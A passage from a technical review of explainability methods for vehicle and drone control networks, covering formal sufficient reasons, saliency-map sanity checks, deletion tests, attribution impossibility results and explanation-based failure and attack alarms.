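VeriX explains one output at a time, but an aircraft makes a series of decisions. Bassan and colleagues' 2023 method extends sufficient reasons to several consecutive actions. It includes the rules by which one situation can lead to the next, so an input that can't change between two steps has to be fixed only once, whereas explaining each step separately would list it twice. Giving the solver the whole chain, with a copy of the network for every step, quickly becomes too slow, so the method checks the steps incrementally, in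 order. On grid navigation and a robot navigation system, it found shorter reasons in less time than earlier methods that also give proofs.

### Explanations from the geometry of a ReLU network

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) derives explanations directly from which of the network's units are on and off. Each on/off pattern corresponds to one region of inputs with flat boundaries, and within that region the network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs. These sums and boundaries describe the network exactly, unlike a surrogate tree, which approximates it.

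To explain why the network chose an action, the method lists the inequalities that define the current region and those under which the chosen action beats the others. It then removes any inequality that follows from the rest. For the braking unit, the whole explanation of a stop is $v - d > 0$.

To explain why the network did not choose another action, the method first checks whether the network would choose that action anywhere in the same region. If so, the explanation is a comparison of two weighted sums. If not, the method switches one unit at a time, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the network would choose the other action, and reports the inequalities that differ. A 2024 method called PICE instead maps all the regions first, which is seldom practical because $n$ units can produce up to $2^n$ regions. The new search can be as slow in the worst case, though Woods and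 colleagues expect it to stop much sooner. They present algorithms but no experiments, so it is not yet known how often the search stops early.

The method is exact, but it has two problems. First, the network may choose the same action on both sides of a boundary, so an inequality can appear in the explanation without being a reason for the decision. Second, the search for an alternative minimises the number of switched units instead of the change in the scene. It may therefore select a region one switch away that requires moving an obstacle ten metres over a region three switches away that requires moving it only one metre.

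The length of these explanations is a further difficulty. A ReLU perceptron with 17 inputs and 128 hidden units could need 128 inequalities with 17 weights each, or 2,176 numbers, to describe one region. Woods and colleagues propose listing the region's corners instead. This list can also grow with the network, contrary to their claim, because even with two inputs a region bounded by ten lines can have ten corners.

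### The price of proof

Proofs are practical only for small networks. With bounds of 3% on the taxiing pictures, VeriX averaged 115 seconds per explanation for a perceptron with two hidden layers of 10 units, 387 seconds for a larger one, and almost two and a half hours for a convolutional network. A solver that only passes ranges through the layers, without splitting cases, could handle a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 ReLU units, but still took about as long. Its explanations are valid but often larger than necessary, because it keeps every pixel whose relevance it can't determine.

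The bounds are narrow as well. For traffic signs, VeriX let pixels vary by 0.5%, which is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary picture. A pedestrian stepping into the road changes pixels by far more, so a proof about a picture of the street without the pedestrian no longer applies. Narrowing the bounds further makes proofs easier, but eventually no pixel is relevant to the decision. This happened with bounds of 1% for one handwritten zero, as in the first row of the stop-or-go table.

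Wu and colleagues compare VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that relies on sampling. Only 15 of 100 Anchors explanations of traffic signs still held after 1,000 alterations per picture, while VeriX's explanations are certain to hold within its bounds. But the Anchors test replaced the background with other images, a far larger change than the 0.5% VeriX covers, so VeriX offers no guarantee against such changes either.

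Even with these narrow bounds, the sufficient reasons for traffic signs contained an average of 357 of the 1,024 pixels. A person can look at these pixels as a picture but can hardly work out why each one is there. Sufficient reasons are much easier to read for a perceptron with named inputs, where a reason might be "the speed and the distance to the obstacle".

Researchers have reduced the computation required in several ways. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cuts the size of reasons for traffic signs by 38% and the time needed to find reasons for digits by 90%. It also shows that the size of a reason helps to detect wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges units that behave alike into a smaller network, whose output is a range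 wide enough to contain the original's output. Any reason that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. If the reason is too large, the smaller network is enlarged in steps, and the reason shrinks.

The method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) needs far fewer solver runs, but it works only for networks that process each input separately and add up the results. A vehicle's network usually has to process its inputs together, as even the braking rule does when it compares speed with distance. According to the paper, the solvers also do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

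## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the network?

Researchers don't know in advance which inputs a network uses, so they test explanations indirectly. They change the network's weights, the highlighted inputs, the training data or the scene, and check whether the explanation or the network's command changes as it should. The evidence gets stronger roughly in that order.

### Scrambling the weights

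A heatmap that explains what a network learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a photo classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the original. They also trained small networks on pictures with shuffled labels. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising the training pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

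Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing program that uses no network. The team's analysis of a single convolutional layer suggests why. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are on. That pattern is uniform across a plain surface but changes at an edge, so outlines can appear even with a random filter.

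With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, but the plus and minus signs no longer matched those in the original heatmap. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image's outline appears in the heatmap whatever the slopes are. A steering display that ignores the signs would therefore hide the part of the explanation that depends most on training.

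VisualBackProp, which ignores PilotNet's last three layers, would fail at the first stage.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the weight test to policies for four video games. Most of the methods passed, except Noise Sensitivity, which blurs one patch at a time and adds up the changes in the values of all the actions. Its heatmaps changed little when the team scrambled the output layer, but changed far more when they counted only the value of the chosen action. A single heatmap for steering, speed and braking together could be similarly insensitive to the output layer.

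Passing the weight-randomization test doesn't prove much, because an explanation can depend on every weight and still be wrong. Gradients with all their signs reversed would pass as easily as correct ones. Failing isn't decisive either, because in a photograph dominated by one bird there is little else to highlight, whatever the weights are. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed.

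### Deleting and keeping inputs

A more direct test is to remove the highlighted inputs and see whether the command changes, or to keep only those inputs and see whether the command survives. As with Shapley values, let $c(S)$ be the command when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, and let $N$ be the set of all inputs. Then

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{c(N) - c(N \setminus S)}{c(N) - c(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{c(S) - c(\emptyset)}{c(N) - c(\emptyset)}$$

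In the braking example, the command is 2 with both inputs and 0 if either speed or distance returns to its baseline. Speed therefore has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Suppose a second car turns 4 degrees if it detects either the left or the right lane line, and 0 degrees if it detects neither. The left line has a necessity of 0, because the right one is still there, and a sufficiency of 1. Someone who measured only necessity would conclude that the left line was irrelevant to steering, or, if they measured only sufficiency, that speed was irrelevant to braking.

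Sufficiency in this sense is much weaker than a sufficient reason, because it is tested with the other inputs at only one value, the baseline, while a sufficient reason has to hold for every value they can take within the stated bounds. The scores can also exceed 1 when inputs oppose each other. For example, the parked car that contributed 8 degrees to a net turn of 2 degrees has a necessity of 4.

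For images, researchers usually delete pixels step by step, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plot the output. If the heatmap is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. In the opposite test, insertion, they start with the image hidden and uncover the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good heatmap gives a large area.

*SPHINX* (2026) applied deletion to a driving policy by masking the most highlighted regions in 13 consecutive frames from one manoeuvre, rerunning the policy and recording the steering. It concludes that its explanations "faithfully capture the causal factors" behind the model's behaviour, but one short sequence is too little evidence for that claim. Steering may change after masking because the policy needed something in those regions or because it reacted to the masks themselves. Masking equally large regions elsewhere would help to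 distinguish these two causes.

The area under the curve can also measure the wrong thing. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) examined a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, one step before any steering, using 300 pedestrians from each of two sets of driving recordings, PIE and JAAD. The heatmaps came from D-RISE, which hides random parts of the picture 2,000 times and records how well the network still detects the pedestrian. In PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the third of pedestrians with the lowest detection confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. The corresponding averages in JAAD were 0.039 and 0.161. Taken literally, this means that the explanations were most faithful for the pedestrians that the network had barely detected.

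The areas are larger in PIE than in JAAD mostly because the area under each curve scales with the detection score. If one score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 and another from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, the first has four times the area, although both halve at every step. The correlation between area and detection strength was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. When Florez-Zela compared pedestrians of similar detection strength, the areas in PIE were still larger by 0.034 to 0.048 in the three middle bands of strength. An engineer therefore can't assume that a faithfulness score measured in one set of recordings will hold in another.

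### Pictures the network never saw

Deletion has the same weakness as occlusion with grey squares. If a black rectangle appears on the road, the network may brake because of the rectangle itself.

Huber and colleagues measured how much this matters. For 1,000 frames of each game, they hid the whole picture, uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, and recorded the policy's estimate of future reward. They covered the pixels with either black, which is close to the background colour of most of these games, or random noise. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man; a larger area is better.

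| Heatmap | Hidden with black | Hidden with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | About as low as random | 2.98 |
| RISE, which averages over many random masks | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Random heatmap | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Occlusion with black patches scored far higher than the other methods when the test also used black, but lower than a random heatmap when the test used noise. With grey patches, the result reversed. This happened even though the team had tuned every method's settings to do well on both versions of the test. In two of the games, when the test used noise and measured the advantage of the chosen action over the others, random heatmaps scored slightly higher than all the methods in the main comparison.

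A good deletion or insertion score shows that a heatmap predicts how the network responds to one kind of damage to the image. Using several kinds makes the test more convincing. Shifting pixels instead of blanking them, as PilotNet's engineers did, avoids leaving a blank rectangle but still distorts the image.

A high score may also depend more on the network than on the explanation method. *Smaller is Better* (2025) applied a pixel-removal test to vision networks for vehicles, including one for traffic signs. Gradients, integrated gradients and smoothed gradients were all more faithful for pruned networks, which had some weights removed, than for normally trained ones. The paper concludes that engineers cannot rely on post-hoc explanations of normally trained networks. If that is right, the remedy has to come before deployment, because an investigator who pruned a copy after a crash would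 get a better explanation of the copy, not of the network that was in the vehicle.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer by training a network on data in which they know what determines the output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used pictures that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Neither method was therefore acting as an edge detector, which would have produced the same heatmap for both networks.

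The deliberate flaw in the driving network, which let cars on the left affect a right turn, was also a planted cue. The researchers tested whether people found the flaw, which is closer to what an engineer needs.

Finding a planted cue shows only that a method can find cues of that kind. Most planted cues are separate objects, and the network has no other way to get the answer. A real policy may respond to low sun, or to the relationship between its own speed and a gap in the traffic, which no patch of the image contains. The network with the planted cue is also never the one used in the vehicle, and a method that works on one type of network may fail on another. The scoring methods that picked out the right region for an ordinary convolutional network did badly on LSTMs given the same artificial data.

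### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first looked at how researchers were using heatmaps to explain reinforcement learning. They collected 46 claims about Atari games from 11 of the 90 papers they surveyed. In all 46, the researchers took a bright area to be what the policy was focusing on. In 40, the researchers also offered an explanation of the policy's behaviour, for example that a racing policy recognised dawn from the colour of the sky and prepared for a new race. Only three of the 46 claims had further experimental evidence.

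Some of the claims could not have been tested. One paper stated that a policy had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating separately which objects are bright in the heatmap, what the policy has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

They then tested three such claims themselves on networks without memory, using versions of the games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. The game therefore drew the altered pictures, with no grey squares or blurred patches. They repeated the experiments with three kinds of heatmap, based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects.

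In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly. Heatmaps were bright at such a tunnel, which fits a popular claim that these policies learn to aim for it. The team moved the wall and its tunnel sideways. The tunnel became dimmer in the heatmaps when moved left and brighter when moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

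In Amidar, the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the player, so the policy might have been using it to guide its route. The team altered the displayed score in four ways: occasionally resetting it to zero, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, or making it count down from 3,000. The policy earned less reward, to differing degrees, usually because the player died early. But the score's brightness changed over time almost as it did in the normal game.

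According to the paper's text, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness are insignificant for all but one of these alterations. But in its table, three of the four correlations for object-masking heatmaps are clearly significant. They are still weak. The largest is 0.274, so brightness accounts for less than 8% of the variation in reward.

In the game Amidar, enemies seemed to get brighter on the heatmaps as they approached the player, as if the policy used their distance to avoid collisions. Across 1,000 frames, the object-masking heatmaps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player. The blurring heatmaps showed a weak one, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the team moved the enemies, this relationship mostly disappeared, and only one enemy still had a significant correlation,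 of −0.13.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are "an exploratory tool" and cannot be trusted to show what causes a policy's behaviour. Their experiments support this, but they are clearer evidence against people's interpretations of the heatmaps than against the heatmaps themselves. The team assumed that a policy that had learned about tunnels would treat a tunnel on the left like one on the right. A network trained on a game that always starts the same way may never have learned to treat them alike, and an uneven heatmap would then be correct. In the score experiment, the heatmaps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it made the policy perform worse, but they didn't show how the policy used it.

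The Breakout test also measured only the heatmap. To find out whether the policy aims at tunnels, one would have to move the tunnel and record where the paddle sends the ball.

For a vehicle, the equivalent is to move the obstacle in a simulator or on a test track and watch the command. This is the strongest of the four tests because it uses no invented pixels and measures the behaviour itself. However, it covers only the scenes tried, and one change often causes others, as when moving a pedestrian also moves a shadow and uncovers whatever was behind. It also doesn't show how the network produced the change in the command. Internal tests, such as switching off GRU units, can help with that. For a vehicle with a memory, the history has to change too, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated alterations would not work well on recurrent policies.

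### What complete and linear scores cannot tell

A test can show that a method failed in particular cases. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on a whole family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. People often use these methods to work out what the network would do if an input were slightly different, but the methods cannot guarantee an answer.

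The theorem applies to scores that are complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. Linear here means that if a network just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the input varies continuously and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. The possible networks must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the actual input and follow straight lines elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

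A braking network that depends only on the distance to an obstacle shows how the proof works. The obstacle is 10 metres away and the baseline is 50 metres.

1. Let network A brake harder as the obstacle gets closer. Its command is 6 at 9 metres, 5 at 10 and 4 at 11.
2. Let network B do the opposite, with 4 at 9 metres, 5 at 10 and 6 at 11.
3. Beyond 11 metres, join both to a command of 0 at 50 metres with a straight line.
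4. Completeness now fixes the score for distance. It is 5 − 0 = 5 for both networks.

Nobody who receives only the score of 5 can tell the safe network from the one that eases off the brake as it approaches the obstacle. Any rule for telling them apart from the score must treat them alike. If it raises the alarm on B with a probability of 80%, it also raises a false alarm on A with a probability of 80%. In general,

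$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Ignoring the network and tossing a coin does equally well. A score of zero is no safer. If the command at 50 metres were also 5, distance would score 0 however steeply the command changed around 10 metres.

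The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce a network like B. Knowing enough about what training produces would restore the guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets, five with named inputs and three with images. They tested how well explanations could predict whether raising an input by up to a tenth of its range would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the named inputs, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

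None of these networks was used for steering. The image result is also less worrying than the results for named inputs, because it concerns single pixels, while engineers who look at a heatmap usually want to know about a whole car or lane line. The networks with named inputs resemble the perceptrons in small vehicles, so their results are more of a concern.

Despite the theorem, a score of 5 is correct as a share of the difference between braking at 10 metres and not braking at 50, but it doesn't describe what the network does at 9 metres.

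Bilodeau and colleagues offer two ways to answer that question. For a small enough change, the gradient is reliable, and here it is −1 for A and +1 for B. For larger changes, one can run the network on many nearby inputs. The paper gives the number of runs needed to test whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, for a network whose output never changes faster than its input. By its formula, five runs are enough to detect this with a probability of over 90% when one input varies, but it takes about 20,000 when ten inputs vary together.

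That takes little computation for a small policy. For the flight controller with 5,600 adjustable numbers, 20,000 runs take about 110 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is impractical for all the pixels of an image. An engineer with an image network has to choose a few changes to test, such as moving the obstacle.

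### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post-hoc methods on eight models and four datasets and found that they often explained the same decision differently. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had encountered this problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way of resolving it.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because the methods measure different things. In Huber and colleagues' Atari tests that hid pixels with black, occlusion best identified what made a situation valuable, and SARFA best identified what favoured the chosen action. Consistent with this, the other methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, while none of the SARFA heatmaps the team looked at did. An engineer explaining why a vehicle turned would want a method like SARFA.

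In other disagreements, such as the one between Grad-CAM and occlusion over photographs, at least one method must be wrong, because both are meant to show which parts of the picture support the label.

Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence, because two methods with the same unsuitable baseline can give the same misleading answer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a training goal, so that developers can set how much the explanations of a network differ. If a network has been trained this way, agreement between its explanations does not independently confirm them.

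When inputs are closely related, a single explanation method can rank them differently for two equally good networks. Suppose engineers train a braking network twice, and one copy relies on distance while the other relies on time to collision. A faithful ranking has to differ between the copies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. An accident investigator can give up stability because only one of the copies was in the vehicle, but a manufacturer needs it to have one explanation for every software version.

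A developer may also want the explanation to be wrong. Gjærum and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to models built to hide a bias. Such a model appears unbiased on the artificial inputs that both methods rely on but is biased on real cases. Tests in realistic scenes are harder to cheat because the model has to behave as it would on the road.

### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

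People who defend heatmaps can accept most of this, because they think a heatmap only has to suggest what to test, not provide proof.

Some explanations have proved correct, such as the heatmaps that led a team to discover gender bias in its network for telling doctors from nurses. In the survey by Atrey and colleagues, the three claims that had been tested were also supported. In one, visualisations suggested that a policy steering a submarine had not learned to surface for oxygen, and in further games most of its deaths were from suffocation. In another, they suggested that a Pac-Man policy had memorised its route. When the researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, the policy went past it.

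These successes probably make heatmaps look more reliable than they are, since researchers are more likely to publish a suspicion that proved correct. When Atrey and colleagues picked three claims to test, they found no support for the ones about tunnels and nearby enemies, and the one about the score was at best half right. Six cases are too few to estimate how often a suspicion drawn from a heatmap is correct. A fair test would also need a comparison group of engineers who form their suspicions from the recordings alone, because many of these ideas might occur to anyone who watched the policy for long enough.

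The defence also depends on someone running the tests, and 43 of the 46 claims were not tested with further experiments. For a driving policy in a simulator, a first check of whether a parked car influenced a decision can be as simple as removing the car and running the network again.

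## Do explanations help while the vehicle is under way?

A program can use an explanation produced during a journey to raise an alarm, or a person can use it to decide whether to take over. The alarm may work even if the explanation is partly wrong, because it only requires a score that rises before trouble. But a person acts on the content, so a wrong explanation can do harm even when the vehicle is driving well.

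### Heatmaps as an alarm

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict the error in PilotNet's steering angle from VisualBackProp heatmaps. They counted errors above five degrees as unsafe. At steering angles of up to 30 degrees, this network detected 42% of the unsafe cases, compared with 18% for a network that used the camera images. Between 60 and 90 degrees, both detected 68%. The paper gives no false alarm rates, and the detection rates mean little without them, because a network that flagged every case as unsafe would detect 100%.

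Errors are rare in recordings of good driving, so Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built an alarm that needs no examples of them. It learns the usual range of a score computed from heatmaps of normal driving and warns when the score leaves that range. In a driving simulator, it predicted up to 98% of failures as much as three seconds ahead. One version of the score is the average change per value between one heatmap $h_{t-1}$ and the next:

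$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big(h_{t,p} - h_{t-1,p}\big)$$

The team thought frequently changing heatmaps could indicate an unreliable network. But increases and decreases cancel in this formula, so it measures only the change in overall brightness. If the highlight jumped from the lane line to the sky without changing the overall brightness, the score would be zero.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this version again on 265 simulated failures caused by bad weather, darkness and deliberately faulty networks. On average it caught 88% of them, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. The team compared it with ensembles, groups of separately trained steering networks that raise the alarm when their commands disagree. This disagreement doesn't explain anything about the scene, but it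 made the better alarm in these tests. An ensemble of five networks caught 94% of failures, with 78% of alarms correct, and took 2.5 milliseconds per picture. The heatmap alarm took 105 times as long as the ensembles.

### Three statistics from six cameras

The most detailed recent test concerns planners much larger than the classic networks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, studied three of them, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which turn pictures from six cameras into a planned path. The attribution method ranks regions of all six pictures together:

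1. Divide each picture into small patches of similar pixels, and join neighbouring patches into groups.
2. Give a set of regions $S$ a high score if the planner produces nearly the same path $\hat y$ from $S$ alone and a very different path when $S$ is hidden. With $V$ as the set of all regions and two weights $\lambda$, the score is

$$F(S) = -\lambda_1\,\|\hat y(S) - \hat y\| + \lambda_2\,\|\hat y(V \setminus S) - \hat y\|$$

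3. Pick the group that raises $F$ most, then the group that adds most to the first, and so on.
4. Rank the patches inside each group in the same way. The amount that each patch adds to $F$ is its attribution.

The two terms apply the ideas of sufficiency and necessity to a whole path. The team then reduced each attribution map to three statistics. The first is the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

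where $p_i$ is the share of the total attribution at pixel $i$. It is high when the attribution is spread over many pixels. The second is the spatial variance, which measures how widely the attribution is scattered within each picture. The third is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality between the cameras. It is 0 if all six have equal shares and 5/6 if one camera has everything. The team expected a planner that depends on one small area or one camera to be more fragile.

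All the tests were open-loop and used recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset, so a "collision" meant only that a planned path overlapped an obstacle in the recording.

A formula combining the three attribution statistics predicted these collisions with an area under the curve of about 0.77 for each planner, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three facts about the scene (how many objects it contained, how spread out they were and how unevenly they were divided among the cameras) reached only 0.55 to 0.64. Ten other facts, such as the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles, reached 0.70 for one planner and less for the others. The attribution statistics did about as well on scenes the team had not used to fit the formula. They evidently contain some information about risk that these simple scene descriptions do not.

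The attribution maps were less useful for predicting how far the planned path would be from the human driver's, with a rank correlation of about 0.30. For UniAD, the car's current speed alone was a better predictor of this error, with a correlation of 0.40. The published tables also adjust the signs so that a higher value means more risk, which leaves it unclear whether narrow attribution actually indicated greater danger.

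### What 0.77 means in false alarms

An area of 0.77 means that a randomly chosen collision case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one 77% of the time. The number of false alarms depends on the threshold engineers set and on how rare collisions are. The table assumes that the scores of safe and dangerous moments follow two bell curves of equal width, and that one moment in 1,000 leads to a collision.

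| Collisions caught | Safe moments that set off the alarm | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 42% | about 520 |
| 50% | 15% | about 300 |
| 20% | 3% | about 150 |

For a planner that makes ten decisions a second, the alarm in the first row would give about four false alarms every second. The alarm in the last row would still give one every three or four seconds, and it misses four collisions in five. The table also assumes one collision every 100 seconds, which is far too high for a real car. At one collision per million decisions, there would be about 1,000 times as many false alarms for each correct one. Even at the table's collision rate, an alarm that caught 80% of collisions could go off in no more than 0.08% of safe moments if it were to give only one false alarm per correct one.

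Engineers could reasonably use such a score to choose which recordings to examine, because a false alarm would waste only some of their time. In Yang and colleagues' tests on new scenes, the highest-scoring tenth of samples contained 40 to 42% of those with the worst path errors, compared with 10% by chance. Computing time is still an obstacle. The method takes 174 to 1,270 seconds per sample, depending on the planner, so a thousand samples would take between two days and two weeks on the team's equipment. The team also warns against treating the score as a safety certificate.

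### Alarms that need less explanation

Reading a planner's internal numbers directly takes much less time. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained linear probes to predict failures from a planner's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map. For one planner, the probes predicted failures two seconds ahead with an area under the curve of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for an alarm based on whether successive plans agreed. They added only 2.67% to the running time. Assuming the same bell curves as before, an alarm this accurate, set to catch 80% of failures, would still go off in 30% of safe moments.

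Predicting a network's errors may not require access to its internal numbers. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared a probe of the internal numbers of a planner called VAD with an alarm that had only the car's motion, its route command and the planned path. The probe scored 0.868 at predicting large path errors, and the alarm scored 0.924. The result was similar for a network that draws lane maps, where the probe scored 0.780 and an alarm that read only the network's output scored 0.825.

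This comparison is missing from the six-camera study. Yang and colleagues deliberately left the length and curvature of the planned path out of their controls because these are so closely related to the errors they wanted to predict. That makes sense for testing whether attribution merely reflects the layout of the scene. But an engineer who wants an alarm would use anything closely related to the error, especially if it is already available without computing attributions.

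### Detecting an attack on a drone

Attribution might be more useful against deliberate attacks, because an adversarial example may alter the reasons for a command as well as the command. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) tests this on a simulated drone that flies around columns to a goal 20 metres away. The drone's network takes as input depth images and the distance and direction to the goal. The attacker has full access to the network and uses its gradients to alter the depth image.

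The drone completed the course in 35% of flights when the team attacked it for five consecutive steps at a random point in each flight. The paper compares this with 97% without attacks, but in those flights the drone also had a steering rule that pushed it away from obstacles, which the team switched off for the attacks. A drone trained and flown without that rule completed 80% of its flights, so the attack itself probably caused less than the full 62-point drop.

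The first detector is a convolutional network that takes as input the SHAP values of all 163,840 pixels in the last five depth images. It correctly classified 80% of 1,000 attacked and 1,000 normal inputs. The second is an LSTM that processes the SHAP values of 48 numbers inside the drone's network over ten steps. These numbers come from a layer that depends only on the images. It was correct in about 90% of cases and needed far less computation.

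Testing on equal numbers of attacked and normal inputs makes the accuracy easy to calculate but hides how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare. Suppose that the LSTM is wrong 9% of the time on both kinds of input and that one input in 1,000 is an attack. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one. A drone that makes ten decisions a second would get nearly one false alarm per second. Since the paper's proposed response to an alarm is to stop the drone, the drone would hardly ever move.

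The contribution of the SHAP values is also uncertain. A sudden change in the 48 numbers themselves might reveal an attack just as well, but the paper's comparison includes no detector that reads them directly. The attacks were also designed only to mislead the drone. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that mislead both the drone and the detector.

### A tenth of a second

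A controller that issues ten commands a second has 100 milliseconds for each, including the time to compute the command. In the attack study, the drone's network used about 50 milliseconds. The LSTM's SHAP values took another 19 and the detector took 1, so the total of about 70 milliseconds fits within the limit. Computing SHAP values for all the pixels took 13.3 seconds. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the drone would have flown 20 metres in that time, the length of the whole course.

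The times below come from different computers and different networks, so they show only the rough scale.

| Method | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|
| VisualBackProp, one backward sweep through PilotNet | 2 milliseconds |
| DeepSHAP for 48 internal numbers | 19 milliseconds |
| Counterfactual for the docking ship, using a tree | 36 milliseconds |
| DeepSHAP for 163,840 pixels | 13.3 seconds |
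| Region search over six cameras | 174 to 1,270 seconds |
| RISE, random masks over six cameras | 203 to 1,539 seconds |

Methods that need only one pass through the network are usually fast enough, but DeepSHAP makes one pass per baseline, and the drone study used 30 baselines. The speed of sampling methods depends on the size of the network. A network that takes 50 milliseconds per input would need over four minutes to process LIME's 5,000 altered inputs one at a time. The small flight controller takes a few hundredths of a second for the same 5,000 runs. A search that has to rerun a large planner after every choice is too slow to use during a drive.

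Halilović and Krivić (2024), in *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, trained a network to imitate LIME's output because LIME was too slow for live use. Their wheeled robot recalculates its path every 200 milliseconds, using a conventional planner rather than a neural network. LIME removes obstacles from the robot's map, reruns the planner and colours each obstacle by how much it pushed the robot off its route. The researchers made 360 of these pictures in advance and used 240 to train an image-generating network, which then produced an explanation in 0.25 seconds.

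That is close to the target but still too slow to explain every plan. The new network also loses what made LIME trustworthy, because it never reruns the planner. If engineers changed the planner's settings, the explanations would keep reflecting its old behaviour until someone retrained the network. The team judged the pictures by eye and found the colours blurred and sometimes different on less important obstacles. They did not measure how often the network picked the wrong obstacle as the main cause.

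### A ship's proposed manoeuvre

People take seconds to read an explanation, so whether it helps matters more to them than how long it takes to compute. In the OCTET study, counterfactual pictures helped participants predict a network's decisions, but no participant had to decide whether to take control, which is the decision the docking displays are meant to support.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) asked four experienced deck officers to supervise a simulated ship's collision avoidance system. The system proposes a manoeuvre, and the officer accepts it or takes over. Its planner, which is not a neural network, simulates many combinations of course and speed, adds up seven penalties for each, such as those for collision risk and breaches of the rules of navigation, and chooses the combination with the lowest total.

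Each explanation is contrastive, meaning that it compares the proposed manoeuvre $\tau^*$ with an alternative $\tau'$, such as slowing down or turning the other way. It mentions only the cost $f$ on which the proposal has the largest advantage:

$$\arg\max_f\,\big[f(\tau') - f(\tau^*)\big]$$

For example, the display might show that the proposed turn keeps the ship further from another vessel. The comparison is accurate because the planner adds up these named costs. A steering network has no such list, so producing the same sentence for it would require a surrogate or an attribution method, either of which might be wrong.

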